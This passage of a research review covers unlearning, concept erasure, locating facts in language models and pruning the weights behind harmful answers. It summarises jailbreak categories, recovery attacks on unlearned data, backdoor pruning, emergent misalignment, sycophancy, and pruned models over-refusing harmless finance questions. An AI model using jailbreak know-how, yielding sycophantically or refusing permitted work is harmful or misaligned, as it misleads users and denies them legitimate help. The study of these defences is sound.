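Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws a horse, and γ is the average distance the edit moves the activations for other concepts. Moving an activation by one unit changes the probability that a concept appears by at most L.

After the edit, a prompt that reliably produced a horse must do so with probability at most ε. Its probability must therefore fall by at least 1 − ε, which requires its activation to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Since a share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, the edit moves their activations too. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. Horse activations must then move by at least 90 units, and the activations of other concepts must move on average by at least 72 units if κ is 0.8, or 18 if κ is 0.2.

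The theorem assumes that L exists and that successful erasure moves every activation in the horse region by some minimum distance. Wang and colleagues checked both assumptions on samples of prompts, and both held. I would examine the step from horses to other concepts more closely.

The coefficient κ is a share of the horse region, while γ is an average over prompts for other concepts, so the proof needs a further regularity condition to connect them. If only a few of those prompts land in the shared area, the average damage could be small even when κ is large. The enlarged regions also include nearby prompts that never produce the concept. A donkey prompt may be one of these for horses, and erasing horses doesn't obviously require moving it.

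A method that could tell such prompts apart might therefore do better than the bound suggests. Existing methods distinguish them only partly. When the TRUST method erased the concept of horses, it moved activations for horses by 15.8 units on average, for related concepts by 8.8, and for unrelated concepts by 3.1.

To test the theorem, Wang and colleagues estimated κ in Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 50 prompts per concept. They counted how many of the target concept's vectors were as close to a related concept's vector as the target's vectors typically are to each other. The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

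They then tried thirteen erasure methods. Averaged over the five targets, none blocked more than 90% of direct requests while scoring above 80 on preserving related concepts, where the original model scores 100. TRUST came fairly close, blocking 94.2% and scoring 76.4 on preservation. STEREO, the most aggressive method, blocked 99.8% but scored only 18.0. Its preservation score also fell steadily as κ rose, from 32.0 for castle to 1.8 for dog. The activations of related concepts moved by 76 units when STEREO erased castles and by 233 to 257 units when it erased the animals, nearly in proportion to κ.

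This fits the theorem well, but four of the five targets are animals with similar coefficients. For five further targets, with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, the average preservation score over four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. The coefficients are also unstable. The coefficient for castle rises to 0.77 at an earlier step of the same model and is 0.72 in SDXL, another image generator, although the ranking of concepts within Stable Diffusion changes little.

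The choice of related concepts is a bigger problem. The related concepts for dog include puppies and labradors, and those for horse include mares and foals. No method could erase dogs and keep labradors, because a labrador is a dog. Some of the measured damage therefore comes from an incoherent request, which is a failure of the first premise. Donkeys, which are not horses, are a fairer test of whether the network stores different concepts in shared structure.

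### Well-connected facts within the forget set

Facts that a developer wants to remove can also share structure with one another. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, examined whether this affects which facts survive unlearning. They built a graph of 1,296 characters, places and other entities from the Harry Potter novels, linking those that appear in the same chapters. They built a similar graph of US senators from Wikipedia. Each question gets an entanglement score based on the names in it:

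score = Σ (number of mentions) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central figure)

A question that mentions Harry once and a character two links away from any central figure scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

The experiments covered four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered higher-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations from +0.39 to +0.51. The method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, which trains a model to give generic answers, reduced the correlations to between +0.16 and +0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs made them negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, with values between −0.14 and −0.25.

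Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared parameters. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of one fact after another, and a well-connected fact shares parameters with many of the others, so it is weakened each time. If so, entanglement within the forget set helps the developer remove facts. But the correlations are weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. The score also measures connections in the source text, which are at best a proxy for structure inside the network.

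To test for causation, they rewrote questions to raise or lower the score while asking for the same fact. After the generic-answer method, raising the score increased recall from 11% to 69%, and lowering it reduced recall from 74% to 12%. After gradient ascent, raising the score reduced recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering it increased recall from 37% to 62%. These differences are large, but the rewriting changed the question, not the network, and naming more people can also give a model clues to the answer.

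Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a simple causal explanation. Questions phrased as if from an authority, such as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average scores. By that explanation, they should have produced less recall than direct questions after gradient ascent, but they produced 5 to 17 percentage points more in all eight combinations.

The score may still help predict which questions a model will answer correctly after unlearning. Shah and colleagues combined it with the model's size, the unlearning method and other details to make such predictions. Given one question that the model still answered correctly and one that it didn't, their best predictor ranked the pair correctly about 83% of the time. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) also estimates difficulty in advance, but from signals inside the model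 instead of a graph of the text.

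## Can the part that holds a fact be found?

Even if a network stores an unwanted fact in a separate part, a developer has to find that part before editing or deleting it. The best-known method of searching for facts is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced along with the editing method ROME.

### Causal tracing

The method damages the model's input and then checks which single repair brings the right answer back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is Seattle, it takes three runs:

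1. *Clean run.* The model processes the prompt normally. The researcher records the activation vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

2. *Corrupted run.* The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.

3. *Restored run.* The researcher adds the same noise but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with its clean value. The later computation continues from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

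Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of effects, where the effect of restoring an activation h is

P(answer | noise, h restored) − P(answer | noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

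Tracing restores activations, though, while editing and pruning change parameters. The activation at layer 15 includes everything earlier layers added to the running sum, so a large effect there doesn't show which layer's weights supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by freezing the MLPs in their corrupted state and repeating the restorations. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, which suggests the MLPs above them do some of the retrieval. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

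### Tracing as a guide to editing

ROME works well at the layers where tracing effects are largest on average, which seemed to support both tracing and ROME. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this match also holds for individual facts. If it does, each fact should be easiest to edit at the layer where tracing places it, such as layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another.

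They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly, and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood at nine layers. For each layer, they computed the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered. For example, noise lowered GPT-J's probability for Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5.

Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits, yet the edits still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

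A ceiling effect explains some of this. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing procedures and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty of room for tracing to help, but it explained at most a further 3.2%. Tracing helped most consistently when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is almost the same as the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

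These results show that causal tracing shouldn't be used to choose which layer to edit, at least for short factual prompts in models of that size. They don't show that facts lack locations, because a successful edit at one layer isn't evidence that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that such an edit can override what other layers contribute. Tracing did give one useful hint about which token to edit, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

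Overriding is a serious problem for removal because it changes the model's answer but leaves the original fact in the weights. A developer therefore cannot tell from a successful edit whether they found where the fact is stored.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch. They gave models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and replaced the activations for her name with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, at as many layers as they could without losing the answer "German". The layers they could not replace formed a minimal path.

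The average path had about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input as a step. A third of the paths in LLaMA and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. If retrieving a fact takes several steps, editing any necessary step may change the answer, no matter where the rest of the fact is stored.

For about four facts in five, Hochman and colleagues also found a second path, usually longer and ending deeper in the network. They don't know whether the models ever use these paths without such an intervention. Even if they don't, the second path could matter to a developer deleting a fact, because the model might start using it once the main path is deleted.

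### Unlearning in the right and wrong weights

Unlearning methods often select parts of a model much smaller than a layer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested three ways of selecting such parts, using questions about fictitious authors. Each method ranked the model's value vectors, which are the vectors that individual MLP units add to the running sum, and unlearning could then change only the top 10%. Unlearning worked better in both models when it was limited to a random 10% instead. On a scale that rewards forgetting and retention together, the random choice scored 0.582 in OLMo2-7B, while the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542. The gap was smaller in LLaMA3.1-8B, where the best method came within 0.004 of the random choice.

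The selection methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the information in a known place:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

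Knowing the right place made almost no difference. Across four unlearning methods and two models, average scores for the right and wrong vectors never differed by more than 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

That conclusion holds only for a model's outputs. In the runs that changed the wrong vectors, the planted vectors did not change, so any information they held about the authors was still there. The equal scores therefore show that changing other weights can override planted information, and that output tests cannot distinguish this from removing it. Lee and colleagues did not try to recover the information afterwards.

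### Scoring a search against a known location

To judge a search method, a researcher needs to know where the information is. Checking the method's results against those of an attribution method, which scores parameters by their contribution to an answer, is circular because the attribution results need checking too. Two methods that both pick units that merely react to the word "lock" will be wrong even though they agree perfectly.

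In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this circularity by choosing which weights will hold the facts before training the model on them. They took 1,200 fictitious people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings, normalization layers and last two layers.

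They then continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data. They used gradient masking so that text about a person could change only the 5% of weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The models' general ability stayed close to that of the originals. Three groups became the forget set and three became the retain set.

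After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed the effect of training on the personal data. A method's precision is the probability that a random weight inside the forget groups' masks scores higher than a random weight outside them, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They calculated several versions of this precision and reported the one most favorable to each method.

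They compared three existing methods with a fourth, OracleGrad. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits MLPs in a fixed range of layers. MemFlex, which Lee and colleagues had also tested, uses gradients to select parts of the network. SimNPO fine-tunes the model without searching for a location. OracleGrad was given the true forget masks and could change only what they covered. It uses Gradient Difference, a simple procedure that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

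The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still reproduced" is the share of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Precision, 1B model | Precision, 7B model | Still reproduced, 1B | Still reproduced, 7B | Change in MMLU, 1B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
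| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

No existing method had a precision above 0.516 for any of the four kinds of data. OracleGrad's high precision is unsurprising because it had the answer key, so how well it unlearned matters more. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. MemFlex also made the larger model forget most of the data with little loss on MMLU, even though its precision was at chance. After MemFlex, the model still ranked the right answers about the retained people first, but gave them an average probability of 25% or less, compared with nearly 100% after OracleGrad.

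Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other people it had memorized, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had their data leaked at least once in 200 prompting attempts. Email addresses leaked for many people after unlearning with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, for fewer with SimNPO, and for the fewest with OracleGrad.

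The other kinds of data fit this pattern less well. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, although its precision was barely above chance. The two methods leaked data about largely the same people, so some records may be hard to unlearn with any method. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, but that model leaked less in general, perhaps only because the attack was too weak for it.

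OracleGrad was given the location, but it also used a different training objective from its competitors. *LACUNA* does not report the natural control, which would be to run Gradient Difference on an equally large set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues included this control but did not test an attack. An experiment with both the control and an attack would show whether OracleGrad's resistance came from the location or the training objective. I suspect it came at least partly from the location, because unlearning that leaves the planted weights unchanged also leaves whatever they hold.

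### Planted facts and learned facts

Both experiments placed the information artificially, and *LACUNA* also put the forget and retain sets in different weights. OracleGrad therefore shows what a developer could achieve if the network already stored the two sets in separate weights. It is weaker evidence about networks where the sets share weights.

The random masks are also unlike anything training would normally produce. They spread each person's data thinly over nearly every layer, so the test is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes only the layers where its designers expect to find facts. However, precision was no better when Boglioni and colleagues measured it within only the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could change.

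Smaller masks would have given a more precise target, but models limited to 1% or 2% of the weights did not memorize the data reliably. Even with 5%, they memorized less than when they could use every weight. Ordinary training may therefore spread such data more widely, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary networks may not be very localized.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) provide some direct evidence on facts that models learned in the usual way. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, they searched for small sets of attention heads and MLP units that support one fact in one question format. When they tested OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, removing such a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. In a second test, they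 blanked out the country's name and restored only the selected components' activations, which recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy.

Parts of a model that hold a naturally learned fact can be found, but they differ between question formats. A developer who removes a fact from a model's open-ended answers may leave the model able to use it on multiple-choice questions.

The result leaves open whether each format has its own copy of the fact. The search penalized any set whose removal harmed other formats, so it would have avoided a store that all the formats share, and may have found only separate routes for retrieving the fact from that store. Elhelo and colleagues also followed OLMo-3-7B through training and checked facts that it could already retrieve in one format. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the fact was not yet available in another format that the model could generally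 handle. This is consistent with separate copies, but it might also mean that training had not yet built the second route.

A search for single units gave less consistent results. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) used 200 well-known names to test seven models and reports MLP units that each respond selectively to one person or place. The evidence was clear in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models.

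### Looking for the source instead of the exit

Ranking components by their effect on the output may favor those that pass a fact to the output over those that look it up. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of causal tracing in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and they tried to find the lookup stage instead. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each layer to predict the sport from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so the researchers inferred that the MLPs in those layers look up the sport.

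They then made the model unlearn every basketball player's sport, each time allowing changes only to certain weights. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards. Random guessing gives 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Weights open to change | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
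| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Targeting the lookup stage worked far better than targeting the components chosen by causal tracing, but only moderately better than training the whole model. Training random components made the model forget hardly anything, although Guo and colleagues used a learning rate chosen for causal tracing, which may not have suited the random components.

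In another experiment, they edited the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained it on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when they had used causal tracing to choose which weights to edit, and about 20% when they had targeted the lookup stage. After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes could also still read the true sport from early layers almost every time.

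But training the whole model, or a random selection of its components, limited relearning nearly as well as targeting the lookup stage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that causal tracing chooses poor targets than that the lookup stage is a uniquely good one. With a broader set of facts, no version recovered more than 7%, so the relearning test could not distinguish the methods.

### Locations that move during training

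A correct location can also go out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned two models and repeatedly measured how much each connection between components affected the output. They summed the changes since the start of training:

distance = Σ |effect now − effect at the start|

Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLPs, even for skills the model had largely mastered before fine-tuning, such as choosing the right gendered pronoun.

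The drift limits what a search beforehand can achieve. For arithmetic, restricting fine-tuning to the 800 components that seemed most important at the start worked better than training everything, but no better than restricting it to 800 random ones. Choosing the components from a model that had already been fine-tuned worked better than either. This result is useful evidence about the cause, but the method requires a full round of training before the search can begin.

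Facts seem to move less than skills, because models appear to store them mainly in MLPs. When Chen and colleagues made a model unlearn the biology questions in WMDP, using located components gave a 73.6% error rate on those questions and 45.7% accuracy on an unrelated science test. Using random components gave 71.6% and 44.1%. For a simple pattern-copying skill, the error rates were 95.5% with located components and 95.2% with random ones. A developer who locates a hazardous fact and later fine-tunes the model for another purpose may therefore get some further use from the old location, but searching again would be safer for a skill.

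## Pruning: which abilities can be cut out alone

According to the fourth premise, changing the structure behind an unwanted ability should leave the network's other abilities intact. Pruning tests this more directly than editing or unlearning does. Editing and unlearning can write a new answer over an old one, so they may succeed by changing weights that never held the target. Pruning only sets weights to zero, so if an ability disappears, the network was relying on those weights in some way.

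In 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues found that a model's safety training depends on less than 3% of its weights. Orgad and colleagues then looked for the weights that produce harmful answers when a model fails to refuse.

### Scoring a weight

They first collected 412 harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. The loss on an answer is L = −log p(answer | prompt), which is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. Each weight w then gets a score, averaged over the answers:

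score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Setting w to zero changes w by −w, so the loss should change by about −w × ∂L/∂w, which is the score with its sign reversed. Removing a weight with a strongly negative score would therefore raise the loss and make harmful answers less likely.

Orgad and colleagues also scored every weight on 412 everyday instructions with ordinary answers. Here they ignored the sign, because they wanted to protect any weight with a large influence on useful answers. They then took a set difference:

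pruned weights = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for ordinary tasks)

The table applies this rule to four invented weights.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Score | Size of score on ordinary tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 | Set to zero |
| B | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.45 | Keep |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.20 | 0.03 | Keep |
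| D | 2.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | Keep |

Weight B supports harmful answers almost as much as A does, but ordinary tasks also depend on it. Removing C would make harmful answers more likely. D is the largest weight, but neither harmful answers nor ordinary tasks depend on it much. In the real experiments, the protected fraction p was at least ten times as large as q.

This procedure scores weights one at a time but removes them all together. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, work out what it can miss. When two weights w and v both go to zero, the change in the loss includes an interaction term,

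w × v × H_wv

where H_wv measures how much the effect of changing one weight depends on the other. Imagine two weights that can stand in for each other. Removing either one might raise the loss by only 0.1, so both get unimpressive scores and the predicted effect of removing the pair is 0.2. If the interaction term is 0.6, the real effect is 0.8. The search can therefore overlook backup routes. This weakens the search but not the results, because the researchers measured behavior after actually setting the weights to zero.

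### How far harmful answers fell

Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They removed at most about 0.001% of the parameters, which is 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak, techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer scored highly only if it complied with the request and gave specific, relevant information. The table shows average scores before and after pruning for three of the attacks.

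| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompt with 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning greatly weakened the ability but did not eliminate it. It reduced the score in every case, though by less than half in two of them. A harder test both disabled the model's refusals and started the harmful answer for it. In this test, on requests that were not used to choose which weights to prune, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen 14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen 32B still scored 0.46.

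Pruning for one kind of harm also weakened the model's ability to produce others. When the researchers chose weights using only requests about malware, the pruned model became worse at producing hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. They had excluded requests that fit both the pruning category and the test category, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. The weights selected for different harms overlapped substantially, but hardly any were also selected for answering trivia questions.

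Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size changed neither harmful answers nor benchmark scores. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the top ones. In Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments, by contrast, randomly selected weights worked at least as well as carefully located ones. A method that can overwrite an answer can apparently do so by changing weights in many different places, whereas one that only deletes weights must delete the right ones.

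Those weights are spread across the model's layers. Refusal depended mainly on a narrow band of layers, so Orgad and colleagues checked whether harmful answers did too. Pruning the selected weights in only one quarter of Llama's layers left its score at 0.61 or above, close to the original 0.67. In the two Qwen models, even pruning the selected weights in half of the layers had much less effect than pruning all of them. The ability to give harmful answers is therefore hard to localize, but it can still be removed because it shares few weights with other abilities.

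### Side effects that benchmarks missed

General ability declined slightly. Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 64% on trivia questions, and its average on reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. Qwen 14B's losses were about the same. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

Pruning did more damage on a test closer to the target. Models learn to refuse some financial questions, such as how to trade on inside information, so Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about finance. Llama gave full answers to 86% of them before pruning and 12% afterwards, and its outright refusals rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten, but they often apologized first. The pruned Llama would be nearly useless as a bank's assistant, although its benchmark scores look good.

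The pruned models could still recognize harm, with some loss of accuracy. Llama classified every harmful request as harmful, but it also misclassified 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. Qwen 14B identified 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%, and misclassified 8% of harmless ones, up from none. On a five-point scale, the quality of explanations of why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen 14B. For these tests, the researchers wrote the start of the models' answers, because the pruned models otherwise tended to refuse to discuss harmful requests.

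Recognition therefore survived far better than generation. This is useful for safety because a content moderation model has to understand harmful material without being able to write it.

### What a selective deficit proves

Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient. A model that keeps only these weights, with all others set to zero, stops working. A harmful answer also needs grammar, facts and planning, which the model uses for other answers too. The pruned weights may be more like the exit in the lock example than the instructions for picking a lock.

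Even the claim of necessity applies only to the network before further training. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models gave harmful answers again, and the classifier's scores largely recovered. The answers' usefulness to a malicious user, which a second model rated from 1 to 10, recovered less. The median rating for unpruned models after the same fine-tuning was 9, while pruned models received many more low ratings. Some of their answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable instructions.

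Orgad and colleagues compare their method to the study of brain injuries, where a selective deficit is also easy to overinterpret. A patient who loses one ability and keeps another may have lost the more fragile of the two. A second patient with the reverse pattern makes the evidence for separate mechanisms much stronger, and neuroscientists call the two cases together a double dissociation. Orgad and colleagues found one between giving harmful answers and refusing, because impairing either ability left the other largely intact.

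They found no such separation between harmful answers and factual knowledge. As a control, they scored weights on 1,000 answers to trivia questions and pruned the models in the same way. In all three models, the ability to give harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. They conclude that only some abilities are separable, so their method would not give as clean a result for every target as it did for harmful answers.

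The control supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that factual knowledge cannot be separated at all. A specific harmful answer needs facts, so it should get worse when facts are removed, even if the network stores them in separate weights. Damage to an ability that needs few facts, such as grammar, would be stronger evidence. The target was also very broad. Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components that supported one type of fact in one question format, and removing them did little harm to other facts.

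An ability can also be separable in one network but not in another. Pruning could remove the ability to detect harmful requests from Qwen 14B while leaving most other abilities intact. No attempt to do the same in Llama 8B succeeded, because detection, factual accuracy and coherent writing all collapsed together.

### The effect of safety training

Pruning worked better on models that had safety training. With refusals working and the start of the answer written for the model, pruning reduced the safety-trained Llama 8B's harmfulness score by 92% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points. Within the same limit on lost accuracy, the largest reduction for the version without safety training was 48%.

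OLMo-3 7B can be studied in more detail because its developers published copies from several stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five points. The attacker writes the start of the answer in both columns and also disables refusals in the second.

| Model | Refusals working | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 after general pretraining | 37% | Not tested |
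| OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo-3 after preference training | 98% | 83% |
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training | 66% | 12% |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, harmful answers seemed highly separable until refusals were removed, because pruning had mostly made the model refuse more. After preference training, in which the model learns to favor better answers over worse ones, pruning also impaired the harmful answers themselves.

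Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training makes harmful answers depend on a smaller and more separate set of weights. But the later OLMo-3 models had also received more training of every kind, and the researchers acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. If they are right, pruning will help least with models that never learned to refuse, where it is most needed.

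Separation also depended on model size. Among Qwen models that had received safety training, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed none. Pruning harmful answers out of the 7-billion-parameter model significantly damaged its other abilities, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed much better separation.

### Abilities that come away with others attached

Shapira and colleagues applied the same method to sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user seems to believe a wrong one. They removed only 1,000 weights from each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The pruned models gave in to users less often, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

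Shapira and colleagues found that the pruned models also changed their answers less often in response to experts, reference works and tool results, even when the model had been wrong and the source was right. The removal would still count as clean by the usual standard. The researchers then selected weights again, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so a third is substantial but far from complete.

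Larger models show a similar pattern without any pruning. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time and one suggested by a credible source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected correct ones.

None of the protected examples showed a model usefully revising its answer, so the method did nothing to preserve that ability. Adding such examples might reduce the damage, since most of the selected weights were specific to sycophancy. But developers can only protect abilities they think of, and standard benchmarks would not have revealed this damage.

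Cruder pruning gives mixed results even for deliberately planted behavior. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports attempts to prune backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. A backdoor that switched off refusals could be removed fairly selectively by deleting whole attention heads or layers, but one that changed the sentiment of the model's text could not. Removing half of the components lowered the sentiment backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58% to about 44%. These methods did not score weights by their contribution to the backdoor, so a more targeted search might do better.

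*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts weights by how widely a network uses them, in order to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages of its training data. The method splits an MLP weight matrix into components that each link one input direction to one output direction. It then ranks the components by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move along a component. Curvature averaged over many texts is high for components the model uses on many of them and low for components it uses for one memorized passage.

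The curvature of a component is λ_i × μ_j, where λ_i depends on its output direction and μ_j on its input direction. The researchers kept the components with the highest products until these made up 60% of the sum of all the products, and removed the rest. For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. They sum to 20, so the first component alone reaches 60% and the other three are removed.

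After this change to three of the model's later layers, some abilities were almost untouched and others were badly damaged.

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Removing recitation left reasoning largely intact but partly impaired arithmetic. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

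The effect on recall varied widely by type of fact. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and recall from memory rely on narrowly used directions in the weights. If so, "factual knowledge" is too mixed a category to be separable or inseparable as a whole, and a developer would find it easier to remove an obscure fact than a famous one.

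### Limiting the spread of bad training

Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from narrow training to unrelated conversations. They asked whether pruning could block the spread while leaving the narrow lesson intact. They used three datasets, on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice, and followed four steps for each:

1. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples.
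2. They had the fine-tuned model answer 1,000 further prompts on the same subject.
3. They scored the original model's weights on those answers and pruned it, again sparing weights that ordinary tasks needed.
4. They fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and compared it with the unpruned one.

Both models then answered open-ended questions. Orgad and colleagues counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was harmful, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data. When a user complained of being fed up with their husband, the unpruned model trained on medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy.

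Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in every model and on every subject. Pruning weights chosen with one dataset usually also helped when the fine-tuning used another. Random pruning had no such effect, and pruning the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, so emergent misalignment and harmful answers seem to depend largely on different weights.

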